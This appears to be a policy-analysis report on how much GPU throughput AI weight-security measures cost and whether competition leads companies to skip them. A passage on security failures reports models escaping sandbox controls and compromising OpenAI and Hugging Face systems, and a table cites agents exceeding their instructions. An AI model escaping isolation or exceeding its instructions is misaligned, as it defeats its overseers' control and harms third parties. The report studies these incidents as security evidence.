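TDISP removes the bounce buffer that slows transfers between a confidential virtual machine and its devices. It gives a GPU or network card direct access to private memory, with encryption in hardware.

None of the studies covered here report GPU throughput with TDISP, but existing measurements suggest what it could achieve. Yin and Wang's B300 copied data at 55.5 GB/s without protection and 11.3 GB/s in confidential mode. If PCIe encryption reduced bandwidth by 11 to 18%, as confidential mode does on NVLink, copies would reach about 45 to 49 GB/s. Restoring a 1.1 GB KV cache would then take under 25 ms instead of 97 ms.

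A service that keeps its model on one GPU and already uses an adapted engine would gain little from TDISP, because it has little loss left to recover. Servers that swap models or move their caches would gain much more. Kernel launches might also speed up, since the GPU could fetch commands from private memory again, but some of their delay comes from preparation that TDISP may not remove.

Large training jobs could gain the most if the network card supports TDISP too. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 4 million tokens per step, a direct path at nearly full network speed would remove almost all of the estimated 38 to 75% loss.

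TDISP would add protection for direct transfers between devices, but customers would have to trust those devices more. A faulty or malicious GPU can reach only shared memory when bounce buffers are used, but with TDISP it could also reach the private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it. TDISP would not stop attacks like TEE.fail, because the data would still sit in the same server memory.

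TDISP is only partly available. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it for Blackwell when used with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. Intel calls its processor support TDX Connect, and an advisory from Intel (2025) already covers low-severity flaws in it on Xeon 6 processors. But *CVM-Store* (2026), an October paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, still describes TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available".

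### Rack-wide protection on Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack would extend confidential mode from eight GPUs to 72. NVIDIA says a single protected area would also cover the rack's 36 CPUs and the links between the chips. A model too large for eight GPUs could then run inside that area, and its GPUs could exchange results over NVLink instead of through the CPU and the network.

The larger area could also help training jobs that span many racks. Suppose each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model still uses eight GPUs, so that a rack holds nine copies. The GPUs can first add up the gradients of all nine copies over NVLink. Each GPU then sends only a ninth as much data to other racks, about 3.9 GB per step instead of 35 GB. At 10 GB/s, the speed of the detour through the CPU on current servers, this would take 0.4 seconds instead of 3.5. Faster GPUs would leave less computing time to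 overlap with the transfer, so large jobs would still benefit from a direct path to the network.

NVIDIA lists Rubin among its supported platforms but gives no benchmark for it. It also says the mode protects GPU memory, without stating whether the GPUs encrypt that memory.

### Leaving the CPU out of the trusted part

A confidential GPU depends heavily on the CPU's TEE. Gu and colleagues explain that the virtual machine holds all sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore also defeat the GPU's protection.

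Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes this dependence. According to Thiergart and colleagues, its AI chip controls access to its own memory, whatever the host's software does, and the chip's firmware verifies the sequence of tasks it runs. For SL5, they want a system in which data is encrypted at its origin and only the AI chip decrypts it. Someone who tapped the server's memory would see encrypted data and would not find the keys on the CPU.

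This approach could also save time, because the CPU could pass on encrypted data without decrypting and re-encrypting it. But tokenization and scheduling would have to move from the CPU to the user's device or the AI chip, which could offset some of the time saved.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that checking each task separately is not enough, because an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract data. Ascend-CC therefore also verifies the order of operations. The researchers suggest that operators could instead, without new hardware, run only large, combined GPU functions that they have verified to be safe both alone and together. Combining functions would also reduce the number of kernel launches, but verifying them would take considerable engineering work.

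Thiergart and colleagues give no throughput figures for Ascend-CC. Companies cannot add its features to existing GPUs with a software update. New security hardware takes years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach chip makers while a new design can still be changed.

### Protection without a trusted chip

Homomorphic encryption is one of two cryptographic methods that avoid the need to trust any chip maker's TEE. A server computes directly on encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the result. The encrypted numbers are much larger than ordinary ones, and the common schemes for this kind of work directly support only addition and multiplication. Programmers have to approximate the other functions in a language model, which adds more computation. Large models typically run orders of magnitude slower under this method.

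Secure multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to two or more servers. No single server can recover the data, but the servers could if they pooled their shares. If both the weights and the prompts are secret, each server must do at least one full set of the model's matrix multiplications. Two servers together therefore have at most the throughput of one unprotected server, a loss of at least 50% before any other overhead.

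The servers also have to exchange messages whenever the model does something more complex than addition. If a model with 32 layers needed 20 exchanges per layer, and each took 0.5 ms, the exchanges alone would add 320 ms per token. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an unprotected H100 running Llama 3.1 8B generated a whole token in 7.6 ms. The servers could process other requests during the wait, but each user would receive answers slowly.

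## Does competition lead AI companies to go without these protections?

Competition probably delays some security work at AI companies, but lost GPU throughput seems to explain only part of the delay. Most protections would set a company's training back by less than two days. The main exception is confidential mode, which could delay training by weeks or months. Companies have also been slow to fix weaknesses whose repair takes almost no GPU time, so they must have other reasons.

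### Why a company might buy too little security

A company pays for all of its own security, but a theft also harms other people. The main worry in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a group working towards SL5, is that a thief could remove the safety training from stolen weights. The developer would then have no control over who uses the model or for what.

Suppose a protection costs a company $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by 5 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. The protection saves the company an average of $0.5 billion a year in theft losses, which is less than it costs, so the company saves money by going without it. If everyone's losses are included, the average saving is $2.5 billion a year, and the protection is well worth buying.

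Competition adds to the pressure to skip protections that slow training, because rivals can release better models first and take customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts part of this argument. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute.

Competition also gives companies a reason to protect their weights, since a thief would get the result of very expensive work. Whether this outweighs the pressure to skip the protection depends on how long the protection delays the company.

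### How many days does a throughput loss cost?

Suppose the compute that companies use for training grows by a factor g each year, and one company loses a share t of its throughput to security. The delay follows in four steps:

1. After T years, an unprotected rival has g^T times the compute it started with.
2. The protected company has only (1 − t) × g^T.
3. To catch up with that level, its compute has to grow by a further factor of 1 / (1 − t).
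4. This takes ln(1 / (1 − t)) / ln(g) years.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. That rate may have changed since then, so the table also includes a slower and a faster one.

| Throughput loss | Delay if compute doubles each year | Delay if it grows fourfold | Delay if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
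| 3% | 16 days | 8 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 55 days | 28 days | 17 days |
| 20% | 118 days | 59 days | 35 days |
| 30% | 188 days | 94 days | 57 days |

The delay stays constant over time. If compute grows fourfold a year, a company that loses 10% of its throughput stays 28 days behind a rival that loses none. Faster growth shortens the delay but doesn't make the loss less serious, because the rival also achieves more in each of those days.

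Applied to the losses in earlier sections, with fourfold growth, the formula gives very different delays for different protections:

| Protection during training | Throughput loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec in the network card | Under 0.2% | About half a day |
| Hardened C++ library | 0.3% at most | Under a day |
| Firecracker instead of Docker, in one reinforcement learning job | 0.5% | About 1.3 days |
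| Confidential mode on eight GPUs, measured | 10–32% | 28–102 days |
| Confidential mode on 1,024 to 4,096 GPUs with 4 million tokens per step, estimated | 38–75% | 126–365 days |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The first three protections could hardly change the companies' order. Confidential mode could wipe out a company's whole lead, so the competitive argument for going without it is strong for large training runs.

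The last row is the least certain. It assumes that gradients have to take the slow route through the CPU, and the slowdown could disappear if each GPU had more work per step. The formula also counts only compute, but better methods and data improve models too, and researchers can keep working on those while a slower run continues.

### When protection pays for itself

According to the same passage, US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a theft could wipe out that lead, even a company that cared only about its own position would have a reason to adopt security measures.

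Suppose the company minds losing a day to a US rival as much as losing a day to a Chinese one. A protection that sets the company back 28 days is then worth adopting if it lowers the chance of such a theft by at least 8 to 15 percentage points. The minimum reduction is 2 to 4 points for a protection that sets the company back 8 days, and 26 to 52 points for one that sets it back 94 days.

Protections that reduce throughput only slightly are therefore worthwhile even if a theft is fairly unlikely. Confidential training that reduces throughput by 30% would make sense for such a company only if it expected a theft and trusted the protection to stop it.

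### The cost in money

A company can avoid the delay by buying more chips, if it can get them. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The table shows what it would have cost to make up for a throughput loss across all of that compute and infrastructure.

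| Throughput loss | Extra compute needed | Extra cost in six months | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1% | $0.28 billion | 1.7% |
| 10% | 11.1% | $0.99 billion | 6.1% |
| 30% | 42.9% | $3.8 billion | 24% |

These figures are probably too high, since some of the spending would not rise with the number of chips and some jobs would not need protection.

Anthropic could have afforded the first two amounts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the same six months at $3.9 billion and its funds at $131 billion. A 30% loss would have used up nearly all of that cash flow. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, and a 10% loss on that compute would waste $80 billion.

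### How secure are the companies?

Companies don't normally publish which of RAND's security levels they have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was one expert's personal estimate, and companies have changed a good deal since then.

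If the estimate was right, the absence of confidential mode was weak evidence about the effect of competition at that time. RAND's list doesn't include confidential computing until SL4, and a company that has not yet reached SL3 has more basic security measures to put in place.

Some of that basic work takes no GPU time. Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Moving those files to a data centre would not slow any training run, though it might inconvenience the researchers. She also mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Encrypting the links between GPUs would not have prevented that theft.

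Thiergart does see competition as an obstacle to the highest levels of security. US government programmes often divide secret information so that each person sees only a small part. She argued that this practice would reduce productivity too much for companies that have to keep pace with competitors.

Her group, the SL5 Task Force, makes a similar point in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches that level. To reach SL5 while staying productive and competitive, companies would need unprecedented coordination with chip makers, data centre operators and governments.

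The Task Force wants US companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Companies could then put off much of the cost until they judged the danger serious enough. This suggests that the Task Force doesn't expect them to accept the full cost now, although it doesn't say so. Both sources describe lost staff productivity but give no figures for lost throughput.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

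Some AI companies have stated in their safety policies that their protections may depend on what competitors do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

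Such clauses are good evidence that companies expect competition to affect their safeguards, but they do not show that either company has weakened its security because of competition.

Anthropic narrowed a security commitment in May 2025, shortly before it introduced stricter protections for its model weights. The changed policy no longer required those protections to stop employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The reason for the change is not documented. Competition may have played a part, or Anthropic may have found that it could not yet stop such people at a reasonable cost.

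xAI set a modest goal. In August 2025 it said that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That corresponds to SL3 at most.

Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 also shows competitive pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company would slow development only together with the rest of the industry, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) also reports the company's statement that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

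Companies list many possible dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about what Anthropic does. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

### Security failures that GPU time does not explain

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

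Anthropic had similar trouble when a misconfigured test environment gave its models access to the internet. In an August account of the changes it had made, the company wrote that the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security" as well as problems with the models' behaviour.

A correct network setting takes no noticeable GPU time, and stronger sandboxes take very little. Throughput is therefore an unlikely reason for these failures. Competition may have left staff too rushed to check the set-up, but that is a guess.

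Both companies tightened their controls after the incidents. This may be because companies tend to underinvest in security until something goes wrong or, more simply, because these two had underestimated what their models could do.

### Companies that accepted delays

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up training time for the sake of safety and security:

| Date | Decision | Reason the company gave |
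|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities |
| September | OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
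| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | To improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment |

The August details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports the September decisions. At the end of November, OpenAI said it had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

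OpenAI's decisions mainly concerned the control of its own models. Anthropic's delay is more relevant to these protections, because the company cited weight security as one of its two main reasons. It also said that no incident had prompted the delay.

OpenAI also accepted a large and continuing throughput loss. After the Hugging Face incident, it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. On a fixed number of chips, that reduces the throughput of those jobs by 17%. Companies measured losses of only 1 to 8% for confidential inference with an adapted engine and long answers, so the size of the loss cannot be the only reason to go without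 confidential inference.

OpenAI did this under heavy commercial pressure. Yicai also relayed reports that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

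In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the delay, which moved the start of pretraining from November to January. He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. If compute grows fourfold a year, a six-week delay is equivalent to a lasting throughput loss of 15%, which is within the range that companies measured for training in confidential mode on eight GPUs.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project puts the effect much lower. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect. A three-day postponement would correspond to a lasting throughput loss of about 1%.

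Six weeks is the delay to one model, while Lifland estimated the delay to AI progress. A company in a commercial race cares about both, so the competitive setback probably lies between the two figures. Lifland's figure is the better guide to whether Anthropic would accept confidential mode for all its training, since that would slow its experiments as well as the final run.

Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. That would be a larger sacrifice than the training delay, equivalent to a throughput loss of about 5%.

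Outsiders cannot easily check any of these decisions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and now needed its chips for the next stage. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if a public statement were false. Yicai reported similar doubts about OpenAI, including that a pause could hide a training run that had gone badly.

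Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the announcement.

Amodei considers the race to the bottom "very real", but argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has seen this first-hand, but he is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures.

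### Customers who want protection

Competition for customers has led several companies to protect prompts. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests from its devices on servers whose operators cannot read them. Google introduced Private AI Compute in 2025, which runs on Google's own AI chips. Meta introduced a similar service for WhatsApp that year, which uses GPUs in confidential mode.

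Meta chose to protect its users' messages, which those users cared about, while it was publishing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download.

Business customers can create demand for protected weights too. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells private deployments in which its models run on a customer's own servers or cloud account. This keeps the customer's data away from Cohere, but it puts Cohere's weights on machines that someone else controls. A TEE can protect the weights on those machines, so both sides have a reason to use one.

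Customers see no similar benefit when a company trains its own model in confidential mode. If companies choose protections based on incentives, confidential inference should spread faster than confidential training. The published record fits that prediction, but the reason could also be technical, because slow links between servers hurt training more than inference.

### Other reasons to go without confidential mode

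**Many companies train on non-NVIDIA chips.** NVIDIA's confidential mode works only on its own GPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs. For systems on other chips, the choice of whether to use such protections depends on what those chip makers offer.

**The software is new.** A company that tested a standard serving engine on Blackwell in mid-2026 might have seen a 30% loss in throughput and reasonably decided to wait for the fixes to reach stable releases.

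Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, which engineers use to find slow parts of a program. If engineers would have used the counters to make a training run 5% faster, losing them has almost the same effect as a 5% loss of throughput. Engineers can do some of this work on unprotected machines with non-sensitive data, but problems that appear only in confidential mode are harder to trace.

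Confidential mode does not fully protect against a state agency, which might reach the hardware, where physical attacks such as TEE.fail can defeat it. A company that owns and runs its data centre also gains less from this mode than one that rents servers from a cloud provider, because it has no outside operator to guard against.

Thiergart argues that a more complex system gives attackers more places to attack, and that SL5 requires companies to make their systems radically simpler. A security team could therefore remove software from its cluster before adding more.

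**Suitable staff are scarce.** Thiergart points out that many technical staff at US AI companies are not US citizens, that government security clearances take too long, and that few engineers would move to a remote data centre.

Competition is also most likely to delay cheap protections by limiting the staff time available for them. An engineer who spends a week replacing risky software cannot spend that week improving the next model. Anthropic is replacing third-party software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, and it plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to Deutscher. If 100 engineers each spent a year on safety and security work at a total cost of $1 million per person, the bill would be about $100 million, or a little over 0.5% of what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its early 2026 rate. But a company competing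 for the same few engineers may find their time harder to replace than the lost GPU time.

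## Would common security standards remove the competitive penalty?

A common standard would remove most of the competitive penalty among companies that follow it, if they lose a similar share of throughput. No standard in force does this yet, because the detailed standards are voluntary and the binding laws mostly leave the choice of protections to companies or later rules.

### Equal rules and unequal losses

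If compute grows fourfold a year, a company that loses 10% of its training throughput falls 28 days behind competitors that lose none. If a common standard makes every company lose 10%, they are all delayed by 28 days and their order stays the same.

The same rule can still slow some companies more than others. Measured throughput losses for confidential training range from 10% to 32%, and a company at the high end would be 74 days behind one at the low end. A company whose chips don't support confidential computing would need new chips or an exemption.

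Foreign rivals may not face the rule. The think tank IAPS estimates in *After Mythos* that China's AI sector is seven to eight months behind the US frontier. If Chinese companies used no comparable protection, a 10% throughput loss in the United States would use up about an eighth of a seven-month lead, and a 30% loss nearly half. A theft could shrink the lead by more than that, so the net effect depends on how many thefts the rule would prevent.

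Fixed security costs burden smaller companies more. A security bill of $100 million a year is small beside Anthropic's spending on compute, but it would add 10% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) warns that strict standards could keep small companies out of the market, and recommends matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity.

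Enforcement also has to be even. A company that secretly skips a protection gains the same 28 days no matter how many rivals comply. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found more gaps in protection where checks or penalties were weak.

Attestation could make some checks easier, because a GPU in confidential mode can prove its settings to a remote inspector. The inspector would still have to find out whether the company trains on other machines that send no reports. A company could also fake the proof with stolen attestation keys, like those in the TEE.fail attack.

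### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, staff and the supply chain to other work. Its main recommendations are:

- zero trust, which means checking every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network
- a hardware root of trust, a fixed component that verifies software before it runs
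- confidential computing
- logs of users' requests and the model's answers
- human approval of critical steps, such as putting a new model into service.

Guo and Tomlinson add that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic at their gateways. They write that detailed record-keeping must not degrade the throughput AI needs, and they expect hardware security and zero trust to allow "the right balance" between protection and speed. They give no overhead figures, so an operator cannot tell from the draft whether confidential computing would reduce throughput by 3% or 30%.

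NIST's draft could become binding later. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contractors already have to follow an earlier, large NIST catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The firm encourages companies to press NIST for flexibility before the draft is final.

Many AI standards are overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) is preparing overlays for the training, deployment and maintenance of AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends overlays, because the usual standards were not written for AI training and companies have to treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise. Improvised controls probably differ in cost from company to company, so they do little to equalise the competitive penalty.

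The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

### The SL5 and SL3 standards

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and published version 0.1 of its standard a year later. The draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, is an overlay on SP 800-53. An updated version from June 2026 has 43 controls in ten families. The draft focuses on buildings, hardware and staff vetting, which take years to arrange, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. One of its main uses would be to protect a company that is close to fully automating AI research.

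Several controls would affect throughput. AI chips in the weight enclaves would have to encrypt all traffic with one another, as Blackwell GPUs do over NVLink in confidential mode. They would also need attestation, memory that the host cannot access, and a check that all code is validly signed. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the combined throughput loss.

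To limit the loss of productivity, they would allow faster experiments outside the enclaves and let less dangerous models run there. A powerful model inside an enclave could also send these weaker models a short research plan to carry out, which would use up little of the limit on outgoing data.

The Task Force's plan to let companies postpone the switch to SL5 does not remove the competitive penalty. Each company sets its own threshold for which models need SL5, so the first to switch would bear that penalty alone. A shared threshold, at which every company had to switch, would avoid this.

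Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though Thiergart and colleagues say contributors do not necessarily endorse it. Verma also contributed, and her company, Tinfoil, could benefit from wider demand for confidential computing.

RAND has been working on a standard for SL3. The programme for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard", but RAND does not appear to have published the text. In RAND's 2024 report, confidential computing first appears at SL4, so an SL3 standard based on the same list of measures would not require it and would probably take little GPU time.

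### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act binds companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that following the Act's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign the code must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, according to the security association ASIS International. The law firm BCLP says they must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

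The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that signatories will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art, unless less advanced ones can rule out the risk. The required level of security could therefore rise as the throughput overhead of protection falls. For example, if adapted serving software became standard, a company would find it harder to argue that confidential inference was too slow.

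California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Because each company writes its own framework, two companies can both obey SB 53 and lose very different amounts of throughput to security measures. A report listed in IAPS's *Scaling Securely* proposes a single format for reporting the risks of internal AI use under both state laws and the EU code, which would at least reduce paperwork.

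A federal law could have more effect on the largest companies. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI contractors. The strictest rules should give protection similar to that of national security systems. They can cover a model's weights, training data and methods, so they might apply to the cluster where a company trained the model.

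The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits. It sets no deadline for the rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The law firm notes that the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity scheme for contractors began with a law for fiscal year 2020 and wasn't finished until autumn 2025.

The table shows who has to follow each set of rules and which of the protections measured in earlier sections it names.

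| Rules | Who has to follow them | Protections named |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239, draft | Nobody | Confidential computing, encryption, sandboxes, rate limits, air gaps |
| SL5 standard, draft | Nobody | Encrypted links, attestation, confined environments, egress limits, air gaps |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Encryption of weights, confidential computing where appropriate |
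| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | None |
| Section 1513 | Pentagon contractors, once the rules exist | None yet |

### Who wants mandatory rules?

Supporters of mandatory rules doubt that companies will buy enough security voluntarily. Nevo shares this doubt in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, but proposes that the government first develop the security tools and then decide whether to require them, reward their use or leave the choice to companies.

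Mitch and colleagues set out the case against mandates. AI companies already have commercial reasons to protect their work, and many have the money and expertise to do it. Strict rules could also slow them down and help competitors in China. The group compared four approaches, using its case studies and 17 interviews:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
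| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval required for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The first approach would do most to remove the competitive penalty, because it would cover every high-risk developer in the country. Mitch and colleagues do not say which approach is best, but they think strict rules may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger is smaller.

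AI companies do not all oppose federal rules. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed its own national framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan (2026), in an Institute for Security and Technology commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that the proposal appeared alongside a bipartisan draft bill. Supporting a national framework does not necessarily mean supporting a particular protection, such as confidential training.

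### Making the protections cheaper

Governments and companies can also reduce the penalty by lowering the cost of protection, which helps even if foreign rivals do nothing.

Government purchasing can compensate a company for lost throughput. But making up for a 10% loss across all of Anthropic's compute would have cost up to $2 billion a year at its early 2026 rate. Nevo cites $4.6 billion for AI-related federal contracts in August 2023, shared among all suppliers. Spending has probably grown since, but contracts seem more likely to pay for a separate protected cluster than for protecting all of a company's training.

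Public research money could pay for hardware that no company wants to develop alone. Nevo wants US agencies to fund the development of confidential computing, attestation and chips that resist physical attacks, at least to the stage where engineers can test them in realistic conditions. Nevo also supports automatic tools for rewriting unsafe software and for formal verification, which could improve security with almost no loss of throughput.

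Pilot projects would show what the strongest protections cost in practice. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for an SL5 inference centre that uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and formally verified rules for exchanges between separate parts of the system. RAND considers such a centre possible with today's technology but too restricted for general use, and recommends pilots. IAPS also wants a small pilot to test feasibility and cost. Nevo suggests starting with inference and estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

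Shared work on open serving software could bring savings sooner. Suppose a service needs 10,000 servers without protection. It would need about 14,300 with a 30% throughput loss, a reasonable first assumption for standard vLLM on Blackwell, and about 10,900 with the 8% loss assumed for an adapted engine generating long answers. The adapted engine would save about 3,400 servers, and every other operator could use the same code. Each company might prefer to wait for someone else to write it, so joint funding would help.

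Published benchmarks would let regulators compare a rule's costs with its benefits, as Section 1513 requires. A useful training benchmark would need to include several servers. Nevo proposes public test centres for attacks on AI hardware, and their machines could also be used to measure throughput. A regulator could then immediately require the protections that reduce throughput less, and delay requiring confidential training until its measured loss had fallen far enough.
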